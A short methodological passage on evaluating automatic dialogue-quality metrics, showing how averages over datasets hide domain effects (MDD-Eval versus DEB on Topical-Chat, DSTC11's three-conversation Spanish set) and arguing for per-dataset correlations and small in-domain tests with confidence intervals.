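Papers on transfer usually lead with an average over datasets, but one domain can account for most of the difference between two metrics. MDD-Eval has an average correlation of 0.476 over six datasets and DEB has 0.407. Almost all of that gap comes from Topical-Chat, where MDD-Eval leads by 0.404. On the other five datasets, the two metrics average 0.468 and 0.465. MDD-Eval's training data included the Topical-Chat domain and DEB's did not.

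The choice of test sets also affects out-of-domain results. To avoid biased data, Zhang and colleagues preferred test sets where reply quality varied widely and most existing metrics already did fairly well. This rule also excludes hard cases such as FED, where the range of quality is narrow. Without HUMOD, PoE's out-of-domain average falls from 0.429 to 0.367.

The DSTC11 organisers averaged the correlations for three languages equally, although the whole-conversation test had 175 conversations in Chinese, 99 in English and 3 in Spanish. With three conversations, Spearman's coefficient can take only a few values. Team 4 and the baseline both scored 0.808 in Spanish, which is what averaging coefficients of 1, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.5 for four ratings would give. Without Spanish, Team 4's average falls from 0.685 to 0.624 and the baseline's from 0.505 to 0.353.

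A report should therefore list the correlation for each dataset, with the number of items, the question, the chatbots, the spread of the ratings and any overlap with the training data. If it has room for only one sentence, the range is more useful than the average. MDD-Eval averaged 0.476, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.62 on the four kinds of conversation in its training data, 0.54 on film dialogue and 0.23 on Twitter, where a rival trained partly on Twitter had 0.30. A developer with a customer-service chatbot would learn more from the separate correlations than from the average.

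Published results can't replace a test on the developer's own conversations, but the test can be small. With 200 rated replies, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.33 for a correlation of 0.2 and about 0.39 to 0.60 for a correlation of 0.5. A test of this size can distinguish a metric that has failed in the new domain from one that still works, but it can't show which of two working metrics is better.
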